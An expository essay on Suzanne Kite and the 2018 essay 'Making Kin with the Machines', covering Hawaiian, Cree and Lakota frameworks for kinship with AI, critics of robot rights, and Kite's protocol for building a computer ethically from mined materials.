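# Suzanne Kite on Indigenous ethics and "Making Kin with the Machines"

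## The 2018 essay: its authors, its target and its three Indigenous frameworks

Suzanne Kite is an Oglála Lakota artist, composer and scholar whose work is about how people should relate to machines, particularly artificial intelligence (AI). The Lakota are a people of the northern Great Plains of North America. Kite is an enrolled citizen of the Oglala Sioux Tribe, according to CCS Bard's *Suzanne Kite*. According to a profile from MIT, she grew up in Southern California and earned a degree in music composition at the California Institute of the Arts (CalArts), then a master's at Bard College in New York State. In 2018 she was a doctoral student at Concordia University in Montreal. She has since finished the doctorate and now directs the Wíhaŋble S'a Center for Indigenous AI at Bard, where she is also Distinguished Artist in Residence and an assistant professor of American and Indigenous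 Studies.

Kite set out her position on AI in July 2018 in *Making Kin with the Machines* (Lewis, Arista and colleagues, 2018), an essay she wrote with three co-authors. It proposed that people make room for AI systems among their relatives instead of treating them as tools or slaves. Jason Edward Lewis, a professor of computation arts at Concordia, is Cherokee, Hawaiian and Samoan, and Kite was his doctoral student. Noelani Arista, a Native Hawaiian (Kanaka Maoli), taught history at the University of Hawaiʻi at Mānoa. Archer Pechawis is a Plains Cree performance artist. Lewis said in a podcast interview, The Good Robot's *Jason Edward Lewis on Indigenous Work in AI* (2022), that Pechawis has been working out how to "indigenize" digital technology since the early 1990s.

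An ontology is an account of what exists and what kind of thing each thing is; the part that matters here is which things count as beings. An epistemology is an account of what knowledge is and how people gain it. Kin, or relations, are any beings, human or not, with whom one has mutual obligations. Protocol, in Indigenous use, is the right way to begin, keep and develop a relationship, and the *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Position Paper* (2020) extends it to relationships with animals, rocks and wind. Engineers use the same word for the standards that let programs exchange data, and the working group behind the paper intended both meanings.

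### Ito's manifesto and the contest

The essay was a reply to *Resisting Reduction* (2017), in which Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, attacked the Singularity, the belief that exponentially improving computers will overtake humanity and solve its problems. Ito called this belief a religion that grew out of the worship of economic growth. He argued that ecosystems run on many "currencies", with no master currency, whereas companies that pursue financial growth above all else behave like cancers. He wanted people to stop thinking of humans versus machines and to speak instead of "extended intelligence", the whole system that joins the two, with designers as humble participants in it.

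Ito (2018) then announced on his blog that the MIT Press and the Media Lab were inviting essays on resisting reduction, "broadly defined". Arista forwarded the call to Lewis. They had already run two video-game workshops together in Honolulu and had been talking for some time about Hawaiian ways of thinking about technology. Lewis and Kite had also been reading about Indigenous epistemologies and kinship with non-humans as part of Kite's doctoral studies, and they brought Pechawis into the conversation.

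More than 260 people entered the competition. After a double-blind review, the judges chose ten winning essays, including this one, and each earned $10,000, according to MIT News' *Reveling in a complex, unknowable future*. The essay opens by criticising Ito, whose Media Lab funded the prizes together with an MIT Press fund.

### The charge, and the circle of relationships

Lewis and colleagues criticise Ito for keeping humans at the centre despite his talk of interconnection. They cite his praise for the IEEE, the engineers' professional association, for starting to write AI design guidelines around human well-being, but they quote only half of his comparison. In *Designing our Complex Future with Machines*, the copy of the manifesto on his own website, Ito praises guidelines built around human wellbeing "instead of around economic impact", and he closes with the hope that people can "flourish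 in harmony with Nature". He was contrasting human wellbeing with profit, so the charge is rather harsh as a reading of Ito. It fits the IEEE better, since the association's 2017 guidelines were subtitled "A Vision for Prioritizing Human Well-being with Autonomous and Intelligent Systems". It also points to a real omission, because Ito never asks in the manifesto whether people might owe anything to the machines.

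The four authors replace Ito's extended intelligence with an extended "circle of relationships" that would include "network daemons" (programs that run unseen in the background), robot dogs and AI of every strength. Their main reason is that many Indigenous epistemologies never placed humans at the top of creation, and that Indigenous communities have kept languages and protocols for dealing with other beings. An ethics of the non-human would therefore not have to be invented from nothing. They borrow an account of respect from the Dakota philosopher Vine Deloria, Jr., who divided it into self-discipline toward other forms of life and the effort to make covenants with them "on a mutually agreeable basis". A covenant with a machine is harder to imagine than self-discipline toward one, because the machine's maker decides what it will agree to.

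"Making Kin with the Machines" also argues from history. Scientists and preachers once declared Indigenous people non-human, and according to the essay, excuses for treating the human-like as slaves debase every human relation they touch, including the master's. This argument holds even for a reader who thinks AI has no inner life, because the damage falls on people. The kinship proposal, however, requires the reader to accept that something other than a human can be party to a relationship. Here the essay turns from general claims to particular traditions, in sections signed individually by Arista, Pechawis and Kite.

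### Hāloa, pono and ʻĀIna

Arista's section of *Making Kin with the Machines* starts with a story. Wākea, the sky, and his daughter Hoʻohōkūikalani had a stillborn son, Hāloa. Kalo (taro), the main food of the Hawaiian people, grew from his buried body. A second son was given the same name, and his elder brother, as the taro plant, fed him and all the generations after him. Taro is therefore family, so Hawaiians still refrain from arguing at meals when poi (pounded taro) is on the table.

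Arista says such stories teach pono, which she glosses as correct, harmonious, balanced and beneficial. By this measure, quality of life shows only in the health of land and people together, and Hawaiian leaders who governed by pono considered future generations as well as their own. She writes that it is very hard to reduce pono to "a measure of one". On this account, Ito's standard of flourishing is not new, since Hawaiians already judge conduct by it, but she disagrees with Ito about how much of the world it should cover.

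Arista applies this measure to AI. People imagine AI as a tool or slave that adds to the wealth and mana (power, life force, prestige) of its developers, and she finds this one-sided in a way that harms both relations among humans and the earth's capacity to sustain them. As an alternative, she writes AI as ʻĀIna, a pun on ʻāina, the Hawaiian word for land, to suggest that people treat these systems as they would treat whatever nourishes them. Land plainly feeds people, but it is disputed whether AI nourishes anyone beyond its owners. Arista asks what mana an AI might have in relation with people and leaves the question open.

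She openly acknowledges that such ideas are hard to convey to outsiders. In 2015 she started a Facebook group, "365 Days of Aloha", to explain one Hawaiian word, a little each day, to people who knew it from the tourist trade as "love", "hello" and "goodbye". Definitions weren't enough, so she added recordings of songs, chants and hula, imagining that she was training a virtual audience. She also sought correction of her own mistakes.

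### Wahkohtowin and the machines that obey

Pechawis writes as a nēhiyaw, a Plains Cree person, and sets part of his section in a speculative future with conscious machines. In the Cree language, everything is either animate or inanimate, but a thing's class can change. Certain toys are inanimate until a child plays with them. A record player is animate, while a record or a radio is not. Neither class ranks above the other, and both have a place in wahkohtowin, the circle of kinship. A Cree speaker can therefore ask where an AI would fit in the family without first deciding whether it is alive.

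He fears "anonymous hyper-intelligences working for governments and corporations" rather than a rogue machine like Skynet, the computer that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. By obeying their owners, these systems would carry out social, economic and military strategies based on the values he holds responsible for genocide against Indigenous people and for environmental collapse.

One of Pechawis's remedies is for Indigenous people to build AI themselves, including programming languages grounded in Cree understanding. He acknowledges that they could produce only a tiny fraction of the world's AI, since they make up 5% of the population in Canada and 2% in the United States. Experience in New Zealand partly supports him. Sapignoli and Hudson (2026), in *Indigenous-led futures in Artificial Intelligence*, describe how Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster, gathered 300 hours of labelled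 speech in ten days and then built its own speech recognition. But Te Taka Keegan, who had led the work on Google's Māori-language interface, judged an entirely Māori generative model too costly and preferred to adapt existing models. Pechawis's other remedy is more speculative. He suggests that a self-aware AI could learn Cree, and that its hosts could then welcome it into cultural life, perhaps even into sacred ceremony.

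Kite wrote the last of the three sections, drawing on Lakota thought to ask how anyone could form relations with AI without an ontology that already counts non-humans as beings.

### The dinner party

Pechawis also reports that in early 2018 he and his wife gave a dinner for mostly Native friends from several nations, where he raised the question of accepting AI into the circle of kinship. Most of the guests opposed it, some with a vehemence that surprised him. One later explained by email that AI had "been advanced already as exploitative, capitalist technology" and that making it kin by that route did not bode well.

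Keith Goulet, a Cree knowledge and language keeper whom Pechawis consulted by telephone, responded quite differently, starting with forms of address. An AI younger than the speaker would be nisîmis, younger brother or sister, and an older one might be nimis, older sister. He would accept an AI into his own circle, "but with a proviso," and gave the example that he would treat a baby giraffe differently from his baby grandchild. So for Goulet, a kin term determines how to address a being but not how much one owes it. He added that many Cree people would flatly refuse to accept an AI, and Pechawis thinks he is probably right.

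Pechawis grants that his guests' fears are well grounded, but answers that in his Cree understanding these machines are still kin, and that the task is to imagine the relationship from love instead of fear. This does not really answer the guest's email, which objected to who makes AI and what for. Pechawis has the same worry about governments and corporations, and affection for the machine changes neither. Arista's section supports a better reply, because it treats kinship as a standard that present AI fails, and so as a reason to object to how companies build it. The guest could still say that a company would happily take the word "kin" and ignore the obligations, and the essay does not rule that out.

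### What four voices can establish

Pechawis draws on a dinner party and a telephone call, which he does not present as a survey of Cree or Native opinion. All four authors say that they speak for neither their own communities nor Indigenous peoples in general. In his interview with The Good Robot, Lewis laughed at the idea of representing "Hawaiian perspectives". Such testimony can establish that some people use ways of thinking in which a non-human relative is an ordinary idea, reflected in grammar and table manners. It can also show that people who think this way disagree about AI, but not how many of them would accept an AI as kin, or that anyone outside those traditions should.

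Lewis and colleagues also admit that they do not know whether their frameworks will scale into general guidelines, "but we must try". The doubt reflects their view that knowledge arises from particular territories and that Indigenous epistemologies do not treat generalisation as a good in itself, so a universal rule drawn from them would lose much of what made them work. Lewis's own examples are local. In *There Is No “Artificial” Intelligence*, Garcia reports that Lewis asked whether machine learning trained on the knowledge of elder fishmasters could help to revive Hawaiian fishponds, where even counting fish in murky water is technically difficult.

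Others have been more ambitious in scale. Ray and Ray (2026), in *Incorporating indigenous knowledge systems into AI governance*, compare the Māori principle of Kaitiakitanga with the Navajo principle of Hózhó and build a governance framework on what the two share. In Australia, Macquarie University's *Relational Futures* (2026) emphasizes authority, with formal decision-making roles for Indigenous people and community control of data. This approach avoids the translation problem because communities would apply their own protocols, but it needs institutions with a mandate. In the 2018 essay, four authors wrote on their own behalf and never claimed to have such institutions.

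The essay's expectations about AI have partly dated. In July 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT, its authors thought AI with full human intelligence was "a long way" off and conscious machines further still. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (Bye and Kuhlmann, 2026) describes how, by 2026, people were working with language models in sustained dialogue, and OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o affected an estimated 800,000 users, many of whom protested that the exchange had mattered to them. The essay's caution about consciousness still holds, since there is no settled account of what these systems are. The retirement of GPT-4o also illustrates Pechawis's point about ownership in a small way, because the company could end the relationship whenever it liked.

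### Uptake

Lewis and Kite presented the essay as a keynote in Montreal on 21 August 2019, at a forum of the electronic arts festival MUTEK. The MIT Press reprinted it as the first of seven chapters in *Against Reduction* (2021), by Arista, Costanza-Chock and colleagues, the book that grew out of the contest. The book's subtitle is *Designing a Human Future with Machines*, although the essay argues against putting humans first. The essay also helped bring about the 2019 workshops in Honolulu. The Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group names it as one of several starting points, alongside a 2017 paper co-authored by Angie Abdilla on Aboriginal knowledge and robotics.

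Some of the essay's later influence came through those workshops. *The Cloud Weaving Model for AI development* (2025) quotes the working group's warning against a purely "Western techno-utilitarian lens" to support small projects that strengthen communities. Pasandi and Pasandi (2026) reach a similar position from posthumanist and feminist theory. In *Alignment Is Not Enough*, they argue that moral standing should follow from relationships, since nobody can verify what an AI experiences. They also include a worked sample of an impact assessment for a companion chatbot, which the 2018 essay lacks.

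Sapignoli and Hudson make the fullest use of the essay, taking Arista, Pechawis and Kite in turn as sources for an AI ethics built on reciprocity. In their paragraph on Pechawis, they present AI as potential kin and leave out the dinner guests, but their conclusion is close to what the guest wrote in the email. They warn that Indigenous AI projects run on the same supply chains and cloud platforms as everyone else's, and that the industry may acknowledge Indigenous AI while leaving its own architectures "largely intact".

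## Kite's argument from Lakota thought about stones, spirits and machines

Kite's part of *Making Kin with the Machines* is only about two pages long. Its heading is the Lakota word wakȟáŋ, which she glosses as "that which cannot be understood", and most of it concerns stones, spirits and a ceremony for making relatives. Kite's contribution to Lewis and colleagues is compressed, and she leaves some of the links between her claims for the reader to supply. The argument runs roughly as follows:

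1. People cannot form relations with AI without an ontology that tells them who can be a relation. They must first know that non-humans are beings at all, including those that are nothing like humans.
2. The Western view treats humans and non-humans alike as resources to exploit, under what the philosopher Jim Cheney calls an "epistemology of control". Slavery is where such an ontology ends. Kite quotes Vine Deloria, Jr.: "Any damn fool can treat a living thing as if it were a machine."
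3. Lakota ethics works through protocol. In the huŋká ceremony, two people become relatives. Anyone who wants to enter it should first consider whether he can provide the feasts, and should give all his possessions for the occasion. The ceremony is for humans, but Kite takes from it a rule for relations with all beings, which is reciprocity.
4. One answer to the question of who can be in relation is whatever has interiority. The anthropologist Philippe Descola uses this term for mind, soul or consciousness, including intention, feeling and the ability to dream. Lakota thought recognises it in animals, ghosts, rocks, trees, weather, medicine bundles, regalia and weapons.
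5. A powerful entity, Tákuškaŋškaŋ, gives breath (niyá) and spirit (šiču), and the spirits come from the stars. Humans can see spirits, draw them out and even bribe them, but cannot create them. An engineer therefore cannot give a machine a spirit, and a machine cannot give itself one, as happens in science fiction. Kite asks whether machines contain spirits already.
6. Stones are ancestors who see, know, speak and want to help. AI consists of materials from the earth as well as code, so a relation with AI is also a relation with the stones and the mines they came from.
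7. It is therefore irrelevant to ask which entities show enough intelligence to deserve a relationship. Non-humans have spirits that come from elsewhere, and their standing is not inferior to that of humans.

Kite starts from computer hardware and traces its materials back to the ground, whereas debates about the moral status of AI usually concern the software and whether it has a mind. She restated the point more bluntly in 2026, writing in *Handdreamers’ Role in the Reforming of the Pupil* that "computers are just melted stones".

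### Family, Lakota and Dakota thinkers, ethnographers

Kite's account of stones comes from her grandfather, Standing Cloud (Bill Stover), who says in a recorded talk that the stones in his hand will speak through him "to help all people". His talk is direct evidence of how one Oglála family lives with stones. It does not show what other Lakota people believe, and in her chapter of the 2020 position paper by the Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group, Kite wrote that her account rests on "the specific teachings within my family". The talk also cannot prove to a sceptic that stones speak, and Kite does not claim that it does.

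Kite turns to Lakota and Dakota thinkers for the wider tradition. Severt Young Bear, Jr. says there is "a right and wrong way" to do the huŋká. The Oglala holy man George Sword calls wakȟáŋ the basis of kinship among humans and between humans and non-humans. The ethnographer J. R. Walker published Sword's statement in 1917, the anthropologist David Posthumus quoted Walker a century later, and Kite quotes Posthumus. The word wakȟáŋ is in square brackets, marking it as a later insertion. Even so, Sword's testimony suggests that kinship with non-humans is older and more widespread than one family's teaching.

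Walker and Posthumus also supply much of the detail, including the rules of the huŋká, the list of beings with interiority and the account of the šiču. Their work can support claims about what Lakota people believed and did, mainly in the nineteenth century, the period Posthumus's article covers. "Interiority" is a term for comparing cultures that comes from a specialist on Indigenous South America, and it does not translate a Lakota word. None of the passages Kite quotes is about computers, so her own extension of these ideas from stones to chips needs its own justification.

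### Critics of this essay and critics of similar views

Direct criticism of Kite's section is scarce. Muriam Fancy summarised the essay for *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021), and NYU ITP's *Issue 6* discussed the keynote version approvingly, as a rejection of the idea that humans matter more than their environments. The plainest objection to AI as kin is still the one Pechawis's dinner guests raise in the essay itself.

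The philosophers David Gunkel and Mark Coeckelbergh hold a similar view, that a robot's moral standing depends on how people relate to it and not only on what is inside it. Their view has drawn much more criticism than Kite's. Many of the objections also apply to her argument, but some do not because she starts from different premises.

### Whether interiority is a test

Puzio (2024), in *Not Relational Enough?*, describes a "properties approach" to robot ethics, in which an entity must have something like consciousness, sentience or intelligence before it counts morally. Gunkel objects that philosophers do not agree on what consciousness is, and that even if they did, nobody could reliably detect it in another being. Pasandi and Pasandi add that any framework requiring verified inner states excludes all current AI by design.

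Kite seems to take two incompatible positions. She offers Descola's interiority, which is a list of properties, as an answer to the question of who can be in relation, but shortly afterwards she says that she is making no argument about which entities qualify. If interiority is required for being in relation, it matters a great deal whether a machine has it, and if that question is irrelevant, it is hard to see why she needed Descola.

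Kite writes only that one answer "could be" interiority, and she never names anything that lacks it, so the test as she uses it excludes nothing. She rejects the demand that a being first prove its intelligence. She puts this better in her 2020 chapter, where she asks readers "to consider at which point one affords respect to materials or objects". That question is about the person's conduct, and people can answer it without finding a spirit in a processor.

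Kite's position is close to that of Gunkel, who writes in The MIT Press Reader article "2020: The Year of Robot Rights" that dividing the world into persons and property is arguably arbitrary and culturally specific. Lakota thought, as Kite presents it, divides the world differently. But Gunkel and Coeckelbergh hold that moral standing follows from relationships, whereas Kite holds that people must know that non-humans are beings before they can relate to them properly.

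Puzio describes owners who held funerals for their AIBO robot dogs when spare parts ran out, and soldiers who risked their lives for military robots they knew to be "just robots". An ethics based on such attachments favours the machines that people love. Kite's ethics extends to ore that no user will ever see, but it requires readers to accept an account of what exists, whereas anyone can observe a funeral for a robot dog.

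### From stone to chip

Kite's aunt, Melita Stover Janis, says in the 2020 chapter that finding a special stone can take years, and that "It's looking for you its whole life too." Such a stone is an individual, with a purpose and a particular person to meet. A chip contains refined material from many places, and no single rock remains in it. If the ancestor is the individual stone, smelting would seem to destroy the ancestor.

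The beings listed in Kite's fourth step include medicine bundles, regalia and weapons, all of which people make. This suggests that interiority in this tradition is not limited to natural things. Many environmental philosophers, by contrast, deny moral concern to intelligent machines because they are neither alive nor natural, according to Gellers and Hoły-Łuczaj in *Consider the Xenobot*. Gellers and Hoły-Łuczaj reject that conclusion.

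Kite's account of spirits does not settle whether machines contain them, however, and given her evidence, she seems right to leave the question open. If humans cannot create a šiču, manufacturing cannot put one into a computer, but she does not say whether manufacturing can remove one. She gives good reasons why a Lakota ontology could include a computer, but weaker reasons for thinking that it does.

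The computer is also distinct from the AI that runs on it. A trained model is a set of numbers that engineers can copy from one data centre to another, leaving the old chips behind. It is unclear how any obligation to the stones in those chips would carry over to the copy. Kite warns against removing "the concept of AI from its materiality", and she is right that no model runs without hardware. Still, this part of her argument supports duties toward the material much better than duties toward the program.

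In *Alignment Is Not Enough*, Pasandi and Pasandi also say that AI systems have bodies, including data centres, energy grids, training corpora and chat interfaces. Kite's account goes further back, to the mine. Joshua Gellers comes closer to her in *Not Ecological Enough*, a reply to Puzio, where he proposes that machines enter the moral universe through their place in the larger environment and their importance to it. By that standard, a machine's damage to a river presumably counts as much as its usefulness.

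### One enslaved object

Kite's most sweeping claim is that nobody is safe under "an ontology which can enslave even a single object". This does not follow logically, because a society could draw the line at the capacity to suffer, using hammers freely but never enslaving anyone who feels pain. The claim is more convincing as history. Wherever a class of exploitable things exists, someone has the power to decide what belongs in it, and colonisers put Indigenous and Black people in it. Such a class is therefore dangerous, even if it does not make slavery inevitable.

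Birhane and van Dijk (2020), in *Robot Rights?*, reject the comparison of robots with slaves and women. They are responding both to Gunkel and Coeckelbergh and to the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, who argued that robots should be slaves. They argue that robots cannot be dehumanised because they were never human. In their view, people recognise dehumanisation by comparing it with how they use machines, so listing slaves and women alongside robots degrades those people.

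The Deloria quotation fits Birhane and van Dijk better than it fits Kite. Deloria objects to people treating a living thing as if it were a machine, which assumes that forcing a machine to perform is acceptable. His objection covers animals and people but not machines. Kite needs a further premise, that there are no mere machines. That premise gives her a reply, because if nothing is a mere thing, nobody can be reduced to one.

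But people still have to use things, so Kite also needs to distinguish use from enslavement. The huŋká suggests a way to do this, since a relative gives as well as takes, while using what Deloria calls "brute force" means taking without giving anything back. On this reading, Kite objects to one-sided taking, which is easier to defend than a ban on using things as instruments.

Birhane and van Dijk concede part of her point. They cite Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which participants believed they were giving another person electric shocks. That person was an actor and nobody was shocked, yet some participants suffered badly afterwards. Similarly, they argue, someone who treats a robot as a slave may come to experience themselves as a slave owner, although the robot suffers no injustice. This is a reason to behave decently toward a human-like robot, but it hardly applies to a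 rack of servers.

### Mines and miners without spirits

Someone who thinks stones are inert can still object to poisoned water and starvation wages. Birhane and van Dijk argue that caring for things is a way of caring for ourselves and respecting those who made them, and they want AI ethics to put human welfare first. Most of what Kite wants for mining communities would follow from their view alone.

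Interiority matters in cases where no person is harmed. Suppose a company mines an uninhabited desert, pays its workers well and sells the metal honestly. An ethics based on human welfare gives little reason to object, but Kite would still ask what the earth received in return. An ecologist could object on behalf of the desert's plants and animals, so the remaining disagreement is about the rock itself, where Kite's case depends entirely on the Lakota ontology.

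Kite does not insist that outsiders adopt the Lakota view. "I am not asking that you think of the computer as 'sacred'," she wrote in 2020, and her invitation to respect materials does not depend on any belief about spirits. Her 2026 essay sounds stricter. She writes that without Indigenous sovereignty, Western theory too easily absorbs Indigenous epistemologies "without their responsibilities", and that people cannot cherry-pick from these epistemologies.

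The two statements are compatible if they apply to different acts. A manufacturer may clean up a mine for its own reasons and owe nothing to Lakota thought. But a manufacturer that advertises its chips as relatives has borrowed a Lakota idea, and Kite would presumably expect it to accept Indigenous authority too. Birhane's doctoral thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), gives a similar example of borrowing. A web search for "Ubuntu", the name of a philosophy and way of life from sub-Saharan Africa, now mostly returns results about a Linux operating system.

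The thesis draws on ubuntu for an ethics of relationships, and Birhane combines this ethics with a firm refusal to count robots among the beings that could have rights. Puzio, however, reports that many sub-Saharan African approaches allow robots to be persons, because they hold that personhood comes through relationships. A relational tradition evidently does not settle by itself whether machines can be persons or have rights.

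Birhane also objects to robot rights on political grounds. In *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale (2024) compare them to corporate rights, which they say have extended the power of capital at the expense of workers, consumers and voters. They call robot rights a "smoke screen" that threatens to shield the makers of harmful systems from legal accountability. OpenGlobalRights answers that recognising a new right does not cancel an old one, and that societies should prepare for such questions early.

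This criticism applies less to Kite than to Gunkel. She doesn't ask for legal rights for machines, and her argument draws attention to the supply chain, which Birhane and colleagues also want people to examine. A company that took her version of kinship seriously would have to account for the mines in its supply chain.

### What anyone owes a particular AI

If everything is kin, knowing that a chatbot is kin does not help anyone decide how to treat it differently from another chatbot or a kettle. Kite does not address this. The huŋká ceremony offers the beginnings of an answer, because people take on a relative deliberately, after considering whether they can provide, and doing so demands a great deal of them. One could say that everything is a being and deserves basic respect, while a relative is a being to whom someone has made particular commitments. Kite does not draw this distinction,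 but it would help her in two places. Interiority would then determine who could become a relative, and protocol would determine who is one.

Brown, Whaanga and Lewis, who all took part in the 2019 workshops that produced Kite's chapter, make a similar argument in *Relation-Oriented AI* (2023). They write that AI systems belong in the circle of relationships, but that their place and status there depend on each community and its protocols. They add that the materials in a system should shape when people engage with it, disengage or abstain. A community could therefore welcome a Hawaiian-language translation app and refuse a facial recognition system. But most AI users belong to no community with such protocols, which leaves open how they should relate to these systems.

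Reciprocity also raises the question of what the machine gives. Klumbytė's *Algorithmic Kinning* (2022) discusses Donna Haraway's idea of making kin, not this essay, but her worry applies to both. Social media algorithms already make and unmake relationships, mostly by matching like with like and repeating existing injustices. She asks who has agency in such kin-making. The machine's maker would set the terms of the exchange, as with a covenant between a person and a machine.

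Kite wrote in 2026 that Indigenous relations with non-humans "rest on millennia of covenants", which also makes the argument harder to extend to new machines. New Zealand's parliament recognised the Whanganui River as a legal person in 2017, as part of a settlement with the Māori tribes who had traditionally lived along its banks. Advocates of robot rights, including Gunkel and Gellers, often cite this recognition, but the blog post *I Am the Text. The Text is Me* objects to using the river as a model for machines. A new data centre has no such history with anyone, so by Kite's own standard the river's example would not be enough to justify giving it the same standing.

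### Refusal

Some Indigenous writers share much of Kite's worldview but reject AI. In *AI is Anti-Indigenous*, a polemic written for the Sogorea Te' Land Trust, an Indigenous land organisation in California, King (2026) calls AI a tool of colonialism and tells readers to stop using generative AI immediately. King does not mention Kite, but she writes that many Indigenous epistemologies regard water as a relative and an ancestor, and she invokes the duty to seven generations. She denies that AI is intelligent or conscious. She also cites Krystal Two Bulls, an Oglala Lakota and Northern Cheyenne activist who describes data centres as modern-day settler colonialism.

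The idea that "everything is kin" does not settle conflicts between possible relatives, such as when a data centre draws down a river. Kite says that non-humans are not inferior in standing to humans, but offers no rule for conflicts among non-humans. King has no difficulty choosing the river over the data centre, because for her only the water is a relative.

By 2020 Kite was working out with her relatives how to build a computer, although she hoped that such machines would eventually need no mined materials. Her argument could also support refusing to build one. If the stones in a computer are exploited ancestors, leaving them in the ground is an obvious way to respect them, and Brown and colleagues explicitly allow for abstaining.

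## Her procedure for building a computer ethically, and the research programme around it

Kite's plan for building a computer, "How to Build Anything Ethically", is a ten-page chapter in the January 2020 Position Paper. She wrote it in discussion with her cousin Corey Stover, her aunt Melita Stover Janis and the Anishinaabe media artist Scott Benesiinaabandan.

The Position Paper grew out of two workshops in Honolulu in March and May 2019, where people from New Zealand, Australia, North America and the Pacific asked what relationship Indigenous people should have with AI. Kite's chapter takes its title from one of the five themes that emerged. The Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group holds that there is no single Indigenous perspective, so it published fourteen separate contributions, including design guidelines, essays, poems and Kite's chapter, which presents one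 family's proposal.

The procedure's standard is the Good Way, the Lakota expression for acting by ethical protocol with regard to seven generations ahead. Kite applies this to planning for seven generations of AI, while Stover speaks of ensuring that the earth provides for seven generations of people. Chipmakers bring out a new generation every couple of years, so seven might pass in fifteen years, whereas seven human generations take closer to two centuries. Stover's longer timescale is the relevant one for a mine.

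### The lodge and the computer

A sweat lodge is a low, covered dome of willow poles where people pray and sing around heated stones. Kite calls it a tool with many protocols, and says that someone who fulfils them all can be sure they built it in a Good Way. She lists eleven steps of building a lodge alongside eleven steps of building a computer.

| Step | Sweat lodge | Computer | What a builder gets |
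|---|---|---|---|
| Apprenticing | Keep the fire for someone else, and wait for a vision before starting a practice | Study, and consult people who know computation, ethics and mining | Instruction |
| Need | A family or community needs a place for purification, prayer or medicine | Say why anyone needs the device | Instruction |
| Stakeholders | Stone spirits, plants, animals, humans, guardian spirits | Mining communities, the materials, their environment, people along transport routes, builders, users | Instruction |
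| Raw materials | Offer tobacco for the sixteen willows and the water | Pay fair wages, repair the land, work toward using nothing newly mined | Instruction, partly out of reach |
| Constructing | Pray at each crossing of the poles | Design circuits that work and also carry symbolic meaning, offering tobacco at each step | Instruction for those who share the practice |
| Internal components | Fire Keepers gather wood and build the fire | Take special care over the processor and memory | Mostly analogy |
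| Waking up | Singers wake the spirits of the stones | A programmer starts the software | Analogy |
| Algorithm | Songs do the most vital work | Design code, training sets and interfaces in a Good Way | Mostly analogy |
| Transformation | Water becomes steam and willow becomes ash | Current becomes information that people can perceive | Analogy |
| Announcement | Hold a feast for the new object's spirit | Name the computer and tell its stakeholders what it is for | Instruction |
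| Death cycle | Reuse the lodge, burn it or return it to the earth | Design for repair, reuse and recycling, and stay responsible afterwards | Instruction |

The instructions are clearest at the beginning and the end, where a builder deals with other people and with the land. The steps in the middle, where engineers do most of their work, are largely analogies. For example, learning that starting a program resembles singing to the stones gives a programmer no reason to do anything differently.

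The lodge column also includes several points at which a person should stop. Nobody begins a practice without a vision or builds a lodge without a need, and Stover says that people must sometimes look elsewhere instead of "decimating an entire family of willows". The computer column is weaker here. Kite says the device is needed to host an AI program in an object created in a Good Way, which justifies the device by how it is built. The people running a real project would have to say what the AI is for and who wants it.

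### Streams and questions

The computer is only one part of an AI system, so Kite proposes eight "protocol streams" that together make a complete AI. In her text, she names seven of them: data collection, the physical device, compensation, the use of the system, the software architecture, the coding language, and governance and oversight. She calls the streams starting points that could become many more.

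Builders then ask eleven questions about each stream. They ask who the elders and knowledge keepers are, which humans and non-humans the process affects (past, present and future), and what raw material it needs. They ask how they compensate stakeholders and how that compensation affects those stakeholders. They also ask how to construct the thing, prepare its parts and run it ethically, and what it transforms. The last three questions are about openness toward those affected, continuing use, and the end of the thing's life.

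The questions work well for data. Caroline Running Wolf, a Crow contributor to the Position Paper, told Davidson that for Indigenous communities data is "the sacred stories and voices of our ancestors". If a developer wanted recordings of elders to train a speech recogniser, they would have to find out who may release the recordings, what the speakers' families receive, and what happens if the families want the recordings back. The last question is difficult because deleting a recording does not remove what a model has already learned from it.

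But the list no longer includes the step about need, and a builder can't answer "no" to any of its eleven questions. They cover how to compensate a community, but not whether it agreed. A mining company could satisfy all of them despite local opposition, provided that it paid well and cleaned up afterwards.

### Following the copper

Copper is a good test of Kite's questions because every server that hosts an AI contains it, though she does not apply them to any single metal herself. Her list of stakeholders begins with the communities where the ore originates, the ore itself and the environment around it. A builder who buys finished circuit boards often cannot name those communities, because smelters blend ore from different mines. The builder would therefore first have to trace the metal, which is presumably part of what Kite means when she asks for transparency in extraction.

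The stakeholders also include people who live with a mine after it closes, whom a builder would miss by counting only the current workforce. In *Everything I Say Is True*, the script of a 2017 performance, Kite lists uranium in a water supply and the cost of mine reclamation among things still happening "NOW".

Kite says compensation can start with fair wages for the humans and, for non-human kin, means repairing the earth to a healthy state. Wages don't help a farmer whose well the mine contaminates, so the builder also owes something to people who never worked there. Kite also asks what effects compensation has, which matters because a payment to a few leaders can split a community. Repair is harder to secure because it has to be paid for after the company has sold the copper. A mining company could set the money aside before it digs, as some governments already require, and the builder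 could buy only from companies that do.

Stover's rule is stricter. He does not want people to take what "can't be replaced in a reasonable amount of time". Copper ore takes far longer than seven generations to form, so by his rule no payment is enough, and the only acceptable copper is already above ground. Kite's long-term goal is similar. She wants research into devices that use no new material and eventually need no mining.

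Copper suits this goal because refiners can melt it down repeatedly without spoiling it, but it is difficult to get out of a computer. A lodge comes apart into willow, cloth and crumbling stone, which people can burn or return to the earth, whereas burning circuit boards to recover their copper poisons the people who do it. The builder would need to design a server that someone can repair and safely take apart. Since Kite holds creators responsible for an object's afterlife, the builder should probably also take the server back.

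Current practice is far from this. The United Nations' Global E-waste Monitor of 2024 estimated that the world produced 62 million tonnes of electronic waste in 2022, of which only 22.3% was documented as collected and recycled. Recycled electronics met about 1% of demand for rare earth elements. Even perfect recycling would fall short while companies keep adding data centres, because old machines hold less metal than the new ones need. Kite's goal therefore depends on new materials or building fewer computers.

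Kite writes at the outset that some of her ideas are not currently possible and that others need investment in research. Still others would require radical change in how technology companies operate and in who profits from the exploitation of resources. She also calls for domestic and international regulation and for a right to repair. Some steps need no breakthrough, however. For example, a manufacturer could already publish repair manuals or tell a mining town what its metal was used to make.

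### Whether the hardware has to come first

Kite writes that AI "cannot be made ethically until its physical components are made ethically". Read literally, this means that no existing AI system has been made ethically, including the Māori speech recognition that Te Hiku Media built. The same reasoning would rule out hospital scanners. Because every AI system fails this standard equally, it gives little guidance. It doesn't help a community choose between a speech recogniser that it controls and one that a foreign company controls, since both contain mined copper.

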